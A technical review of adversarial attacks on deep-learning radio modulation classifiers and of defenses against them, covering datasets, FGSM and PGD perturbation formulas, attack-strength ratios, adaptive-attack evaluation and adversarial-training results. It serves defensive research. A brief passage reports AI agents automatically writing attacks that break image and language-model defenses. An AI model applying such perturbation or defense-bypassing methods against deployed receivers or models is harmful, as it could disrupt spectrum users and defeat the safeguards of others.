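# Defenses and certified robustness for deep radio modulation classifiers

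## What does a modulation classifier do, and how is an attack on it measured?

A modulation classifier takes a short stretch of received radio signal and identifies the scheme the transmitter used to put information on it. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn to recognize each scheme from labeled examples. As with image classifiers, an attacker can make the network give the wrong answer by adding a weak, carefully calculated signal, called a perturbation, to the received one. Researchers have tried to defend against such attacks by training on perturbed signals, taking a vote over many noisy copies of a signal, filtering, and rejecting inputs that look suspicious. Judging these defenses requires some radio vocabulary, knowing who is attacking whom, and a measure of attack strength.

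### Constellations and I/Q samples

A radio transmitter sends a steady wave, the carrier, and conveys data by changing the wave's amplitude, phase or frequency. Modulation is the rule for those changes. At each instant, the receiver records two numbers, the in-phase component I and the quadrature component Q, which are the projections of the wave onto a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency. A wave of amplitude A and phase φ has I = A cos φ and Q = A sin φ, so the pair determines both amplitude and phase, and the receiver doesn't need to record the fast carrier itself. These pairs are called I/Q samples, and a list of them is the usual input to a modulation classifier.

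A digital modulation scheme permits only certain (I, Q) points. In each time slot, the transmitter sends one of these points, called a symbol. A plot of the permitted points is called the scheme's constellation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) has two points with opposite phases, and quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) has four, at phases of 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) also varies the amplitude, so the points of 16-QAM form a four-by-four grid and those of 64-QAM form an eight-by-eight grid.

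| Scheme | Points | Bits per symbol | Distance between nearest points, at equal average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| QPSK | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 16-QAM | 16 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 64-QAM | 64 | 6 | 0.31 |

The distances are in units of the signal's root-mean-square amplitude. A dense constellation carries more data per symbol but tolerates less noise, which is why many links switch schemes as conditions change.

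The classifier always receives a distorted version of the ideal constellation. Transmitters smooth the jumps between symbols with a filter, which blends each symbol into its neighbors. A small mismatch between the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators makes the constellation spin, reflections off buildings add delayed copies of the signal, and the receiver's electronics add noise.

### Who needs to identify a modulation

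In an ordinary link, the protocol tells the receiver which modulation scheme to expect. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme when the receiver doesn't have that information. Military users need to recognize an opponent's signals in order to jam, intercept or demodulate them, as Wong, Clark and colleagues explain in *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020). The main commercial use is dynamic spectrum access, in which many users share frequencies without strict individual licenses. A cognitive radio, which senses its surroundings and adapts its transmissions, has to detect when a band's primary user is active and may transmit only when the band is free. Spectrum monitors can compare modulation types to find the source of interference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, single out ground-to-air links in civil aviation as a case where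 this matters. Cooperating radios can also benefit, because the transmitter doesn't need to use bandwidth to announce every change of scheme if the receiver can identify it.

Engineers used to identify modulation schemes with hand-designed statistics, or by calculating how likely the received signal was under each candidate scheme. The likelihood method is optimal in theory, but it requires knowledge of the channel, and its exact form takes too much computation to be practical. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) instead fed raw I/Q samples to a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along its input. Engineers measure signal quality by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger,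 and at −10 dB the noise is ten times stronger. At low SNR, the network performed as well as the best hand-designed features did at an SNR 2.5 to 5 dB higher. Above about 5 dB, the two approaches performed equally well.

### The datasets and the networks

Most experiments on attacks and defenses use two public datasets from the RadioML series. RML2016.10a has 220,000 simulated signals of 128 I/Q samples each, in 11 modulation schemes (eight digital and three analog), at SNRs from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. RML2018.01A came with *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017). It is larger and harder, with more than 2.5 million signals of 1,024 samples each, 24 schemes, and SNRs from −20 to 30 dB.

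The two networks that recur in this literature come from the same papers. VT-CNN2 is a small network with two convolutional layers of 256 and 80 filters, a fully connected layer of 256 units, and an output layer with one unit per modulation scheme. The first convolutional layer filters I and Q separately, and the second combines them. ResNet is a deeper design borrowed from image recognition. Its shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes it possible to train a network with many layers.

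The data have known faults. In their 2016 paper, O'Shea and colleagues noted that their network mistook wideband FM for one form of AM (AM-DSB) even at 18 dB. They attributed this to pauses in the voice recordings used for both, when only the carrier remains and the two signals look the same. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, blame an error in generating the dataset, which they say left the AM-DSB examples as plain Gaussian noise. On either account, some examples contain nothing to classify. A corrected dataset, RML22, rebuilds the simulated signal chain to remove such artifacts. On it, the classifier in *CNet* (2026) reached about 50 percent accuracy overall and still confused AM-DSB with wideband FM, 16-QAM with 64-QAM, and QPSK with 8PSK. Dataset errors therefore explain only part of the confusion, and the rest comes from the signals themselves. The 2016 paper used about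 eight samples per symbol, so a window of 128 samples holds at most 16 symbols, and a 64-QAM example can include no more than a quarter of the points in its constellation. If the bits in an 8PSK example happen to select only every second one of its eight phases, its samples cannot be distinguished from those of a QPSK signal.

Nearly all of this is simulation. That is less of a problem for radio than for vision, because transmitters are man-made and a simulator can use the same equations. But Wong and colleagues warn that captured signals contain distortions that a simulation may leave out. Papers also split the data differently, with some training on half of RML2016.10a and others on 60 or 70 percent, so small differences between their accuracies mean little.

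### Why average accuracy is low without any attack

A newcomer to these papers will be struck by how poor the classifiers look. On RML2018.01A the undefended ResNet tested by Maroto and colleagues was right on 60.8 percent of unattacked signals, and a variant of VT-CNN2 on 45.2 percent. The cause is the range of SNRs. Half of the levels in RML2016.10a lie below 0 dB, where the noise is stronger than the signal, and at −20 dB it is a hundred times stronger. No method can do much there. A classifier that was right 90 percent of the time at 0 dB and above, and guessed at random among 11 schemes below, would average just under 50 percent. (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy did give 87.4 percent as their accuracy across all SNRs, on an early version of the data. The same paper puts its classifiers at around 50 percent at −6 dB, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.)

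Accuracy at a stated SNR is more informative than accuracy over a whole dataset. Huang and colleagues trained eight deep networks on RML2016.10a, ten times each with different random seeds. The best accuracy at any SNR was 91.59 percent, which an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the samples in order) reached at 12 dB. All eight networks still confused 16-QAM with 64-QAM to some degree, and almost all mistook wideband FM for AM-DSB. The ResNet did worse than its record in image recognition would suggest. The clean accuracy that a defense has to preserve is therefore around 90 percent if a paper reports results on strong signals, and far lower if it reports them on a whole dataset.

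### Two kinds of attacker

The obvious attacker is a third party who transmits interference. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2021), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, consider an eavesdropper near the transmitter who decodes its signal and transmits a matching perturbation in real time, relying on the modulation to stay the same for many symbols. Because this attacker cannot modify the classifier's input directly, the perturbation must cross its own radio channel, which weakens it and shifts its phase, and must arrive synchronized with the signal. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, found that perturbations designed for this channel sharply reduce the classifier's accuracy, while those designed without considering it fail to fool the classifier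 at limited power.

The other attacker is the transmitter itself, hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper. The defender is whoever runs the classifier in both cases, even though this attacker may be protecting a private conversation. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal has no timing problem and knows exactly what it is sending, though not the noise and fading at the eavesdropper's receiver. However, its intended partner must still be able to decode the message. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes attacks that limit the increase in bit error rate or the change in the spectrum's shape, and notes that error-correcting codes can help the partner. In *Low-Interception Waveform* (2022), a perturbation with about 1 percent of the signal's power cut the rate of correct recognition from 94 percent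 to almost zero in ideal conditions.

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) calls this second case "self protect" and distinguishes it from "direct access", in which the attacker adds the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. Direct access is the usual laboratory setting and the most favorable one for an attacker, so accuracies measured in it tend to understate how well a receiver would do against a distant jammer.

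Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the network's trained weights. A black-box attacker knows none of its internals, and a grey-box attacker knows some of the system, such as the architecture or the training data. Attacks can work well even without full knowledge. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) used a substitute network of a very different design to compute a single perturbation meant to work on any input. They shifted it in time at random and added it to signals bound for VT-CNN2, where it did nearly as much harm as a perturbation computed on VT-CNN2 itself. They called the attack black-box, but Flowers, Buehrer and Headley point out that it assumed knowledge of the entire training dataset, which makes it grey-box by the definitions above.

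### How an attacker calculates a perturbation

During training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce its loss L, a number that is large when it gives the correct label y a low score. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input x to make the loss larger. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which small changes to x raise the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes one step:

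δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here δ is the perturbation and ε its size limit. Every I and Q value moves up or down by exactly ε. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + βε · ∇ₓL(x + δₖ, y))

The factor β sets the length of each step, and P moves the result back into the permitted region if a step leaves it. PGD takes more computation but usually finds a more damaging perturbation of the same size. Maroto and colleagues used 20 steps in their tests.

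Two definitions of size are in use for that region. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. This convention comes from image research, and FGSM as written above uses it. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Sadeghi and Larsson argue that it is the natural choice for radio because its square is the perturbation's energy, which the attacker has to transmit. Their one-step attack, often called the fast gradient method (FGM), moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a chosen l2 norm, instead of along the gradient's signs. For each wrong label, they use a bisection search to find the smallest norm that changes the classifier's answer, then keep the smallest perturbation across all labels. An input of 128 I/Q samples has 256 values, so an FGSM perturbation that changes each value by ε has an l2 norm of √256 · ε, or 16ε.

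Robust accuracy is the share of attacked signals that the classifier still gets right. Measuring it with a weak attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. A defense that stops FGSM may fail against PGD, or against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defense.

### How strong is the attack?

Two ratios express the power of a perturbation. The signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) is signal power divided by perturbation power, so a higher SPR means a weaker attack. At an SPR of 20 dB, the perturbation has 1 percent of the signal's power and a tenth of its amplitude. Some papers use the inverse, PSR, which only changes the sign in decibels. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is perturbation power divided by noise power, so a higher PNR means a stronger attack. Sadeghi and Larsson introduced it to measure how well a perturbation is hidden. When the PNR is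 0 dB or less, the perturbation is no stronger than the noise already present at the receiver.

Since some papers report one ratio and some the other, comparing them takes a conversion. Zhang and colleagues use

PNR = ε²(SNR + 1) / ‖x‖²

where ε is now the l2 norm of the perturbation, ‖x‖ is the l2 norm of the received signal, and both ratios are plain numbers, not decibels. The "+ 1" is there because x already contains noise. Its energy is the signal's plus the noise's, or SNR + 1 times the noise's, and so ‖x‖²/(SNR + 1) is the noise energy alone. If SPR means ‖x‖²/ε², rearranging gives

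SPR = (SNR + 1) / PNR

At an SNR of 10 dB (a factor of 10), a PNR of 0 dB (a factor of 1) gives an SPR of 11, or 10.4 dB. A PNR of −10 dB (a factor of 0.1) gives an SPR of 110, or 20.4 dB.

| SNR | SPR at a PNR of 0 dB | SPR at a PNR of −10 dB | SPR at a PNR of −20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 3.0 dB | 13.0 dB | 23.0 dB |
| 10 dB | 10.4 dB | 20.4 dB | 30.4 dB |
| 18 dB | 18.1 dB | 28.1 dB | 38.1 dB |

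Sadeghi and Larsson exclude noise from the signal power, so their SPR in decibels is SNR − PNR, which gives 10 dB where the table has 10.4 dB. The difference is negligible for strong signals, but at an SNR of −10 dB, a PNR of 0 dB corresponds to an SPR of 0.4 dB if the signal power includes noise and −10 dB if it does not.

The table also shows that "below the noise" is an imprecise description, because the same label covers very different perturbation strengths relative to the signal. A perturbation with the same power as the noise has half the power of the received signal and noise combined at an SNR of 0 dB, but less than 2 percent at 18 dB. With a fixed SPR, the perturbation's strength varies relative to the noise instead. Across a whole dataset, an SPR of 20 dB is a serious attack on the strong signals, but it puts the perturbation far below the noise on the weak ones, and the classifier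 already misclassified most of those.

Even so, an attack at an SPR of 20 dB can sharply reduce an undefended network's accuracy. In white-box tests by Maroto and colleagues on RML2018.01A, with an l-infinity limit and the perturbation added directly at the input, PGD at that strength cut ResNet's accuracy from 60.8 percent to 17.7 percent, and a weaker attack at 25 dB cut it to 24.6 percent. When they added ordinary noise after the perturbation, at an SNR of 20 dB, to imitate an attacker further up the link, accuracy under the 20 dB attack rose only to 25.1 percent. Random noise with 1 percent of the signal's power would barely affect these classifiers, since an SNR of 20 dB is near the top of the range they train on, so the harm comes mainly from the perturbation's direction rather than its power.

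## What test shows that a defense withstands an attacker who knows it?

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the classifier's loss to find damaging perturbations. If a defense makes that gradient unreliable, both attacks become less effective and the measured robust accuracy rises, although damaging perturbations may still exist around every signal. Robust accuracy under any one attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Researchers who retest published defenses have often found that true robust accuracy is far below this bound.

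### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine image defenses from one machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design left the attacker with a missing, wrong or useless gradient. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

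One cause is a step with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, so a small change in the pixel usually has no effect but occasionally flips a digit. Its designers had measured 50 percent accuracy under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Their attack reduced accuracy to zero at the same perturbation size.

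Randomness can also mislead an attack. Another defense resized and padded each image at random, so a perturbation tuned to one random draw failed on the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many more draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, a method they call expectation over transformation, and cut accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. In other defenses, the computation is so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or explodes before it reaches the input. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, fell from a reported 46 percent to 9 percent.

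The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The better one kept 47 percent accuracy, and the retest gave no reason to revise its designers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy. The combination's reported accuracy of 80 percent fell to 30 percent in the retest because the network had trained against an attack too weak to make it much more robust.

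Obfuscation can happen by accident. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attacked two neural receivers for 5G, which recover transmitted bits and leave the final error correction to a conventional decoder. A 100-step attack through the whole chain did no more harm than a one-step attack or random noise of equal power. The decoder, which was designed only to correct errors, had flattened the gradient over its ten rounds of calculation. In one receiver, the gradient was about ten thousand times smaller than that of a loss computed just before the decoder. When Saini and colleagues switched to that earlier loss, half of the data blocks failed at an SPR of 10 dB. Random noise had to be about 8.5 dB stronger to do the same damage.

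### Adaptive attacks and standard ones

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the tester constructs after the designers have fixed every detail of the defense. The only restriction on the attack is the threat model, which states limits on what the attacker knows and how large the perturbation may be. If the designers then change the defense, the tester has to reconsider the attack.

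By 2020 nearly every new defense paper included an evaluation against what it called adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and still broke all of them. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without considering how the new one differed. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and much of the effort went into choosing a consistent loss, one for which a higher value always meant a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimizer can maximize it without changing the classifier's answer.

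*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test with no settings to adjust. It contains two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output, and a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradient. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

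The two PGD versions differ in their loss, and the reason matters for anyone reading PGD results. Let zᵢ be the network's score for class i and pᵢ the probability it derives from the scores. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ (summing over the wrong classes i)

If the network is almost certain of the right label y, then p_y is close to 1 and every coefficient is close to zero. The computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein's second loss is a variant of

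−(z_y − largest wrong score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

in which any such constant cancels. On one image classifier the cross-entropy version of the attack left 89.48 percent accuracy and the other version left none. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients to the same rounding in networks for reading ballots, so overconfidence alone can be enough.

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image defenses, lists each model's best known accuracy and its AutoAttack accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). A standard attack cannot be designed in advance for a new detector or an unusual voting rule, and Tramèr and colleagues make the stronger claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

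That judgment is becoming outdated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had AI agents write attacks on published image defenses. The best combination of agents broke 87 percent of simplified textbook versions and 37 percent of the real implementations. Those agents ran on 2025 models, so current agents can probably break well over 37 percent of the real implementations. In *Claudini* (2026), agents discovered attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that a new defense should at least survive this kind of automated search.

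In recent retests by people, defenses have mostly failed too. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that its adaptive attacks bypassed 12 language-model defenses, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. But some defenses have held up. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined image defenses that compress the input before classification. One compressor only masked gradients, but with two others that produce highly realistic reconstructions, the classifier lost little accuracy under adaptive attack.

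### Attacking the whole system

For a denoiser or filter g placed before a classifier f, the system under test is f(g(x)). An attack on f alone tests a receiver that nobody intends to use. The tester should follow the gradient through both parts, or, if g has no useful derivative, exploit the fact that a denoiser changes its input only slightly. BPDA then treats g as the identity when computing the gradient:

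∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

Diffusion-based denoisers, which work in many small steps, need particular care. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of work on robustness testing, lists incorrect gradients through these denoisers as a distinct source of inflated results.

To defeat a defense that includes a detector, a perturbation must cause a wrong answer without raising an alarm. In *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) used PGD steps that pushed toward an error while the classifier was still right, then pushed the alarm score below its threshold once the classifier was wrong. This attack left an autoencoder detector with 10 percent accuracy. The detector's original test had used an attack that ignored it. Tramèr and colleagues describe another attack, which makes the input's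 internal features resemble those of an unattacked input from a different class, so that the input appears normal to the detector.

A randomized defense calls for the averaged gradient

(1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

over n independent random draws tⱼ at every step. Croce and Hein used 20. The tester also has to run the finished perturbation through the defense several times, because one lucky or unlucky draw says little. For an ensemble, the attack needs the gradients of all the members and the rule that combines their votes. A perturbation computed on one member shows only whether it transfers to the others. Adversarial training adds no component to attack, but the test should be stronger than the attack used in training, with more steps, several random starting points and a second loss.

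### Warning signs in a results table

A reader who can't rerun an experiment can still check its results for patterns that a working attack should not produce. Most of these patterns come from Athalye and colleagues, who warn that checking for them may not catch every case.

- PGD does less harm than FGSM at the same power. PGD can take more than one step, so it has probably got stuck. Near-equality is suspicious too, as in the 5G receivers.
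- A black-box attack does more harm than a white-box one. AutoAttack's results include a defense that silences all but the strongest units in each layer. Random search cut its accuracy to 20.44 percent, while the two PGD versions left 39.99 and 32.34 percent.
- Random noise finds errors that the gradient attack misses, or does as much damage at equal power.
- Accuracy levels off above zero as power grows. An attacker with unlimited power can replace the signal with one of another modulation, so accuracy has to reach zero eventually. A plateau near 9 percent on an 11-scheme dataset is no exception: that is the score of random guessing, which a strong jammer gets without calculating anything.
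- Accuracy rises when the attack gets stronger. A PGD attacker with a larger allowance can always use less of it.

The last point applies less strictly to FGSM, because it always uses the full perturbation it is allowed and can overshoot. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* tested it on a network with no defense. At the highest perturbation powers, the network's classification of a 16-QAM signal moved back toward the QAM family, and the attack only narrowly succeeded because the network misclassified the signal as 64-QAM.

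### How the scoring changes the result

Suppose a receiver with a detector gets 100 attacked signals, classifies 20 correctly, rejects 50 and misclassifies 30. Its robust accuracy is 70 percent if rejections count as successes and 20 percent if they don't. Zhang and colleagues count them as successes. This suits a radio that can safely treat a rejected signal as unknown and stay off the channel. It suits their own military scenario less well, because the receiver there is an eavesdropper trying to learn an opponent's modulation, and rejecting a signal leaves its modulation unknown.

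Under the first rule, a detector that rejects everything scores 100 percent on attacked signals. The only way to prevent this is to fix the false rejection rate, the share of clean signals that the detector rejects, before comparing defenses. Zhang and colleagues set it at 10 percent for the systems they compared. They tested only signals at an SNR of 10 dB, and a threshold chosen at that SNR may reject far more clean signals at lower SNRs.

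Rejecting signals can also inflate clean accuracy. Their defended classifier scored 75.5 percent on clean signals without the detector and 78.7 percent with it. If the second figure covers only accepted signals, discarding difficult ones could explain the increase, and the receiver correctly classified about 71 percent of all clean signals.

Several attacks also need combining. If one attack fools the first half of the test signals and another fools the second half, each leaves 50 percent accuracy, and so does their average. An attacker who tries both wins every time. The right score takes the worst attack for each signal separately:

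robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ cₐ(i)

where cₐ(i) is 1 if the receiver gets signal i right under attack a and 0 otherwise. The difference is sometimes small. For the defense that silences most units, the strongest single attack left 20.44 percent and the four together left 18.50. It can also be drastic. In a benchmark of 16 image models and nine attacks at 20 strengths, which *Auto-ART* summarizes, worst-case accuracy was below random guessing even where the average had improved.

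### Is the worst case realistic?

Radio adds two choices that image researchers rarely face. The first is where the perturbation enters. Maroto and colleagues call accuracy under attack "robustness" if the perturbation goes straight into the classifier and "security" if noise is added after it. Under their 20 dB attack, adversarial training raised ResNet's robustness from 17.7 to 32.5 percent, but its security only from 25.1 to 32.8 percent. The apparent benefit thus drops from 14.8 points to 7.7 when noise is added. With their VT-CNN2 variant, the benefit is about 20 points either way.

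The second choice is whether the attacker knows the exact signal and can align the perturbation with it. A transmitter protecting its own signal can do both, as in *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), where the perturbed signal reaches an eavesdropper through one of five simulated channels. A separate jammer must either use a perturbation that works at any time offset or detect the signal and synchronize with it before transmitting.

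Wong and colleagues argue that attacks borrowed from image research are of limited concern to deployed radios. The channel, the hardware and the receiver's own processing all distort a perturbation, so the attacker has to raise its power. For a transmitter hiding its own modulation, they argue, the power needed would ruin the message it is trying to send. Keeping the network's details secret makes an attack harder still. Saini and colleagues likewise describe their attack at the antenna as evidence of a weakness in the receiver model, not as an attack that someone could transmit.

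Some of these obstacles can be overcome. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) studied classifiers that recognize individual transmitters. Its attacker waited for a packet, synchronized and then sent one universal perturbation, up to a millisecond late. The perturbation missed the start of the packet, but with more power it was almost as effective as perturbing the whole packet. *SATversary* (2025), on satellite transmitters, assumes that synchronization is possible and gives a $440 radio as an example of sufficient hardware.

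An attacker's ignorance of the channel also protects the receiver less than it seems to. In the 5G experiments, both improved attacks made nearly every block fail when the attacker knew the channel. On unseen channels at an SPR of 12 dB, one attack caused errors in about 0.01 percent of blocks on the larger receiver, and the other in 23 percent. Testing only the first attack would have made an unknown channel look like a defense on its own.

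Secrecy is harder to evaluate because its value depends on what leaks. Athalye and colleagues think a credible threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the system. An attacker can more plausibly query a cognitive radio, whose transmissions show what it decided, than a passive eavesdropper, which may never reveal its answers. But an opponent who captures or buys a radio also gets the weights, and replacing the network in every deployed receiver takes time.

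A white-box attack at the classifier's input is the better test for comparing defenses because it doesn't depend on one laboratory's choice of channel or on the defender keeping anything secret. A test meant to forecast what a distant jammer will achieve also needs a channel, a timing error and a separate power budget, and it must still assume that the attacker knows the defense.

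## How much robustness does adversarial training buy, and at what cost in clean accuracy?

Adversarial training held up best of the nine image defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested. The method attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the right label for each perturbed signal. It adds no filter or detector to the finished receiver, which therefore runs as fast as before. However, training takes longer, and in every radio experiment described here, accuracy on unattacked signals fell.

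### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss over N training signals small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small instead:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation δᵢ, no larger than ε, that does the most harm to signal xᵢ with label yᵢ. The outer minimum is the defender's problem: choose the weights so that even this perturbation does little harm. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so FGSM or PGD stands in for it. Maroto and colleagues describe the resulting loop in four steps:

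1. Perturb. Take some training signals and run FGSM or PGD against the classifier as it currently stands.
2. Classify the perturbed signals and calculate the loss against their correct labels.
3. Backpropagate, which gives the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. (The attack in step 1 used the gradient with respect to the input.)
4. Update the weights with a small step that lowers the loss.

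The loop makes many passes, called epochs, through the whole training set. Perturbations from one epoch are of no use in the next because they were computed for weights that have since changed. A classifier that saw the same perturbations in every epoch could learn to ignore them and remain just as vulnerable to new ones.

Recalculating the adversarial examples slows training. An ordinary training step takes one forward and backward pass through the network, and each PGD step adds another, so seven-step PGD multiplies the computation by about eight. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, needed 14.68 hours on one graphics processor for 200 epochs of adversarial training with ten-step PGD. Training a denoising network on clean signals alone took 1.21 hours. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Design method for signal modulation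 recognition oriented to adversarial robustness*, measured a much smaller difference, with each epoch taking 113 seconds for ordinary training, 245 with FGSM and 298 with 20-step PGD. The last figure is hard to explain, since 20 extra passes should take far longer than FGSM's single extra pass.

A common variant keeps some clean signals in the loss:

α · L(f(x), y) + (1 − α) · L(f(x + δ), y)

The first term protects clean accuracy and the second builds robustness. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) weights the two equally. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) also combines them, but calculates the perturbations on substitute networks. These perturbations don't depend on the classifier's changing weights, but they are probably not the worst ones for it. The objective in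 *SafeAMC* has no clean term, which may be one reason it loses so much clean accuracy.

### SafeAMC on RadioML 2018

Maroto and colleagues tested adversarial training on RML2018.01A, with a million training signals and an l-infinity limit on the perturbation. They used seven PGD steps in training and 20 smaller ones in testing. They trained each network in three ways: normally, against attacks at an SPR of 20 dB, and against stronger attacks at 15 dB. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the columns marked "noise", the attacker is further up the link, so the signal picks up ordinary noise at an SNR of 20 dB after the perturbation.

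| Network | Attack in training | Clean | 25 dB | 25 dB, noise | 20 dB | 20 dB, noise | 15 dB | 15 dB, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | none | 60.8 | 24.6 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 25.1 | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| ResNet | 20 dB | 36.1 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 32.8 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| ResNet | 15 dB | 31.2 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| VT-CNN2 | none | 45.2 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
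| VT-CNN2 | 20 dB | 37.2 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 13.7 | 15.9 |
| VT-CNN2 | 15 dB | 32.4 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 27.8 | 28.8 | 21.4 | 22.7 |

Adversarial training at 20 dB lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy by 24.7 points, or about two-fifths, and raised its accuracy under attack at the same strength by 14.8 points. VT-CNN2 lost 8.0 points of clean accuracy and gained 20.0 points under attack. The ResNet led VT-CNN2 by more than 15 points on clean signals before adversarial training, but was slightly behind afterwards.

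Stronger attacks in training improved VT-CNN2's accuracy under every attack but lowered its clean accuracy by another 4.8 points. They lowered the ResNet's accuracy in every column, including the 15 dB attack it had trained against. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the more complex network fits the perturbed training signals too closely and generalizes badly. They conclude that the strength of the training attack should be tuned for each network. The ResNet's results are also consistent with underfitting. Its accuracy fell only from 31.2 to 28.1 percent between no attack and the strongest one, as one would expect if it had learned only the few distinctions that a 15 dB perturbation cannot blur. Accuracy on the training signals would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

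The channel noise mostly helped the undefended networks. It raised the undefended ResNet's accuracy under the 25 dB attack by 9.5 points, while the adversarially trained ResNets changed by less than one point in any column. As a result, the undefended ResNet scored 34.1 percent under that attack and the ResNet adversarially trained at 20 dB scored 34.0. Training at 20 dB therefore lowered clean accuracy by 24.7 points without improving accuracy against a weak attacker who isn't at the receiver.

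The test attack optimized only one loss function. If a stronger attack did not further reduce the accuracy of the undefended networks, which had less left to lose, it could only make adversarial training's trade of clean accuracy for robustness look worse.

In a smaller experiment on RML2016.10a, Maroto and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced VT-CNN2's clean accuracy most for AM-DSB, wideband FM, 16-QAM and 64-QAM. AM-DSB and wideband FM are already hard to separate in this dataset. The trained network could no longer tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM because a 20 dB perturbation may actually turn one into the other.

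There is also some evidence that adversarial training leads to better features. Maroto and colleagues trained VT-CNN2 with and without adversarial training on simulated digital signals, then used FGSM to push one BPSK signal and one QPSK signal toward the BPSK label. The perturbation moved the BPSK symbols in seemingly random directions with the ordinary network, but with the adversarially trained one it suppressed their quadrature component, which an ideal BPSK signal doesn't have. The QPSK symbols moved closer to the BPSK points with the adversarially trained network than with the ordinary one, but it still classified them correctly. This is what an optimal classifier would do, since it judges symbols by their distance from the permitted points. However, two signals are weak evidence for a general claim, and the drop in clean accuracy means that the network also lost some useful features.

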